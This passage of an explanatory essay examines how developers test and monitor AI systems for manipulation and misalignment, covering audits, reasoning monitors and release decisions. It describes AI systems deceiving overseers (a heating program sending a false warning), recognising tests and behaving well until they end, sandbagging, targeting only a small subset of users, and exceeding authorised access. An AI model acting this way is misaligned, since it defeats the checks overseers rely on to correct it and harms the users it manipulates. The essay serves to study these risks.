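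OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for influence operations. If a hundred accounts use a model to spread the same false story, the pattern may be obvious in the company's records, though each request looks harmless. Monitoring makes less sense for an AI tutor that frightens a pupil into studying, because this happens in private, looks much like ordinary teaching, and will have affected her before anyone can notice it. The Gemini experiments also show that testing before release can find manipulative replies that nobody asked for, even if it cannot predict how much harm they would do.

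Both companies are mainly concerned here with people who use a model to manipulate others. A system that misleads its own overseers, like the heating program that sends the caretaker a false warning, would fit better under what Google calls misalignment and OpenAI calls loss of control.

For misalignment, Google does consider a system's inclinations as well as its abilities. A model crosses the first threshold when it can learn enough about its situation, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google may still accept the risk from such a model if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations needed to cause significant harm. Checking abilities first is reasonable, because if a system can't deceive its overseers, its aims matter less and are easier to check. But this means Google has to start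 relying on evidence about aims at the point where a model may be able to falsify that evidence.

### Systems that recognise a test

In an *alignment audit*, investigators look for objectives that a system's designers did not intend. They can read the system's reasoning, examine its internal activity, or put it in situations where a bad objective would affect its behavior.

Suppose that 20 of 100 systems have a bad objective, and that an audit catches 80 per cent of them and never flags a good system. It catches 16, so only 4 of the 84 systems that pass are bad, or about 5 per cent. Now suppose that half of the bad systems recognise the audit and behave well until it is over. The audit catches 8 of the other 10, so 12 of the 92 systems that pass are bad, or about 13 per cent. If all the bad systems recognise the audit, 20 per cent of those that pass are bad, the same as with no audit. The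 investigators might not know which case they were in, because an audit that finds nothing looks the same whether the systems are good or have recognised it.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe how this could get worse. A model in the lowest tier can tell that it is being tested if prompted to consider the possibility, and may deliberately underperform if instructed to. A model in the middle tier can reliably escape detection by a variety of tests. In the highest tier, monitoring can no longer reliably determine whether the model is evading human control.

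Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, also undermines tests of ability. A system that hides its skill at persuasion will seem less capable than it is, so testers need some reason to think it was trying before they trust a low score. Even without sandbagging, a single round of capability tests may miss what the same model could do with better tools or prompts, so OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound.

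A system can also pass a test without detecting that it is being tested. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage bad habits only in the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it for this. An auditor who picked 50 users at random would have had a 36 per cent chance of including none of that 2 per cent, in which case the chatbot would have looked safe. The auditor would need about 150 users to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

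When the researchers withheld the notes that identified such users, the chatbot also gave harmful replies to some other users, so an auditor posing as an ordinary user would soon have noticed. A system that can't easily tell people apart is more likely to treat an auditor as it treats everyone else. This is a reason to withhold facts about individual users, largely regardless of how much those facts help a persuader.

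### Reading a system's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the heating program wrote "a false boiler warning would stop him turning it up", a reader could learn why it sent the warning, which the caretaker could not learn from the warning itself.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that uses such reasoning along with other evidence. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These check the model's actions and any available reasoning for problems such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. This takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

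A system's *monitorability* is how well people can follow what it is doing in this way. Monitorability can fall if a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, or if its written reasoning leaves out what influenced the model. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports reduced monitorability, so this evidence about aims may be getting weaker as models become more capable.

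According to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, OpenAI called in November 2026 for leading developers to adopt common safety standards that would make further progress depend on monitoring. To pass an initial capability threshold, a developer would first have to show that people could still monitor the system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI accepts that monitoring becomes harder as capability grows.

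Internal activity should be harder for a system to falsify than its written reasoning, but it is also harder to interpret. A detector for manipulation, like the probes for a user's age or education, might pick up little more than wording, such as the vocabulary of guilt trips. It would then miss a manipulator who used different words, and might flag a tutor explaining what a guilt trip is.

### When testing finds a problem

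Checks before release sometimes work. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from that November, confirms that the company held the model back. It also acknowledges that developers can't yet rely fully on alignment, and describes containment and monitoring as further layers of protection.

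For the decision about release, it was enough to know that GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded its authority. The tests did not have to establish whether it had a bad objective, misunderstood its instructions, or pursued a good objective too eagerly. A developer can often act on bad conduct without knowing its cause, just as a school can dismiss a tutor for selling shares to pupils without finding out whether he thought the shares were a good investment.

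A test is less informative when it finds no problem. OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update did not stop the release, and asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI later said that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models could use tools. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it delayed its largest planned training run while it gathered some of that evidence.

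Manipulation is likely to be harder to catch than a model exceeding its authority. Investigators can compare a record of the files and websites a model opened with a list of those it had permission to open, but there is no such list of what an AI tutor may say to a discouraged pupil. To judge whether the tutor's warning about an exam was manipulative, an investigator would have to know how well prepared the pupil was, what the tutor knew about that, and perhaps why it chose to worry her.
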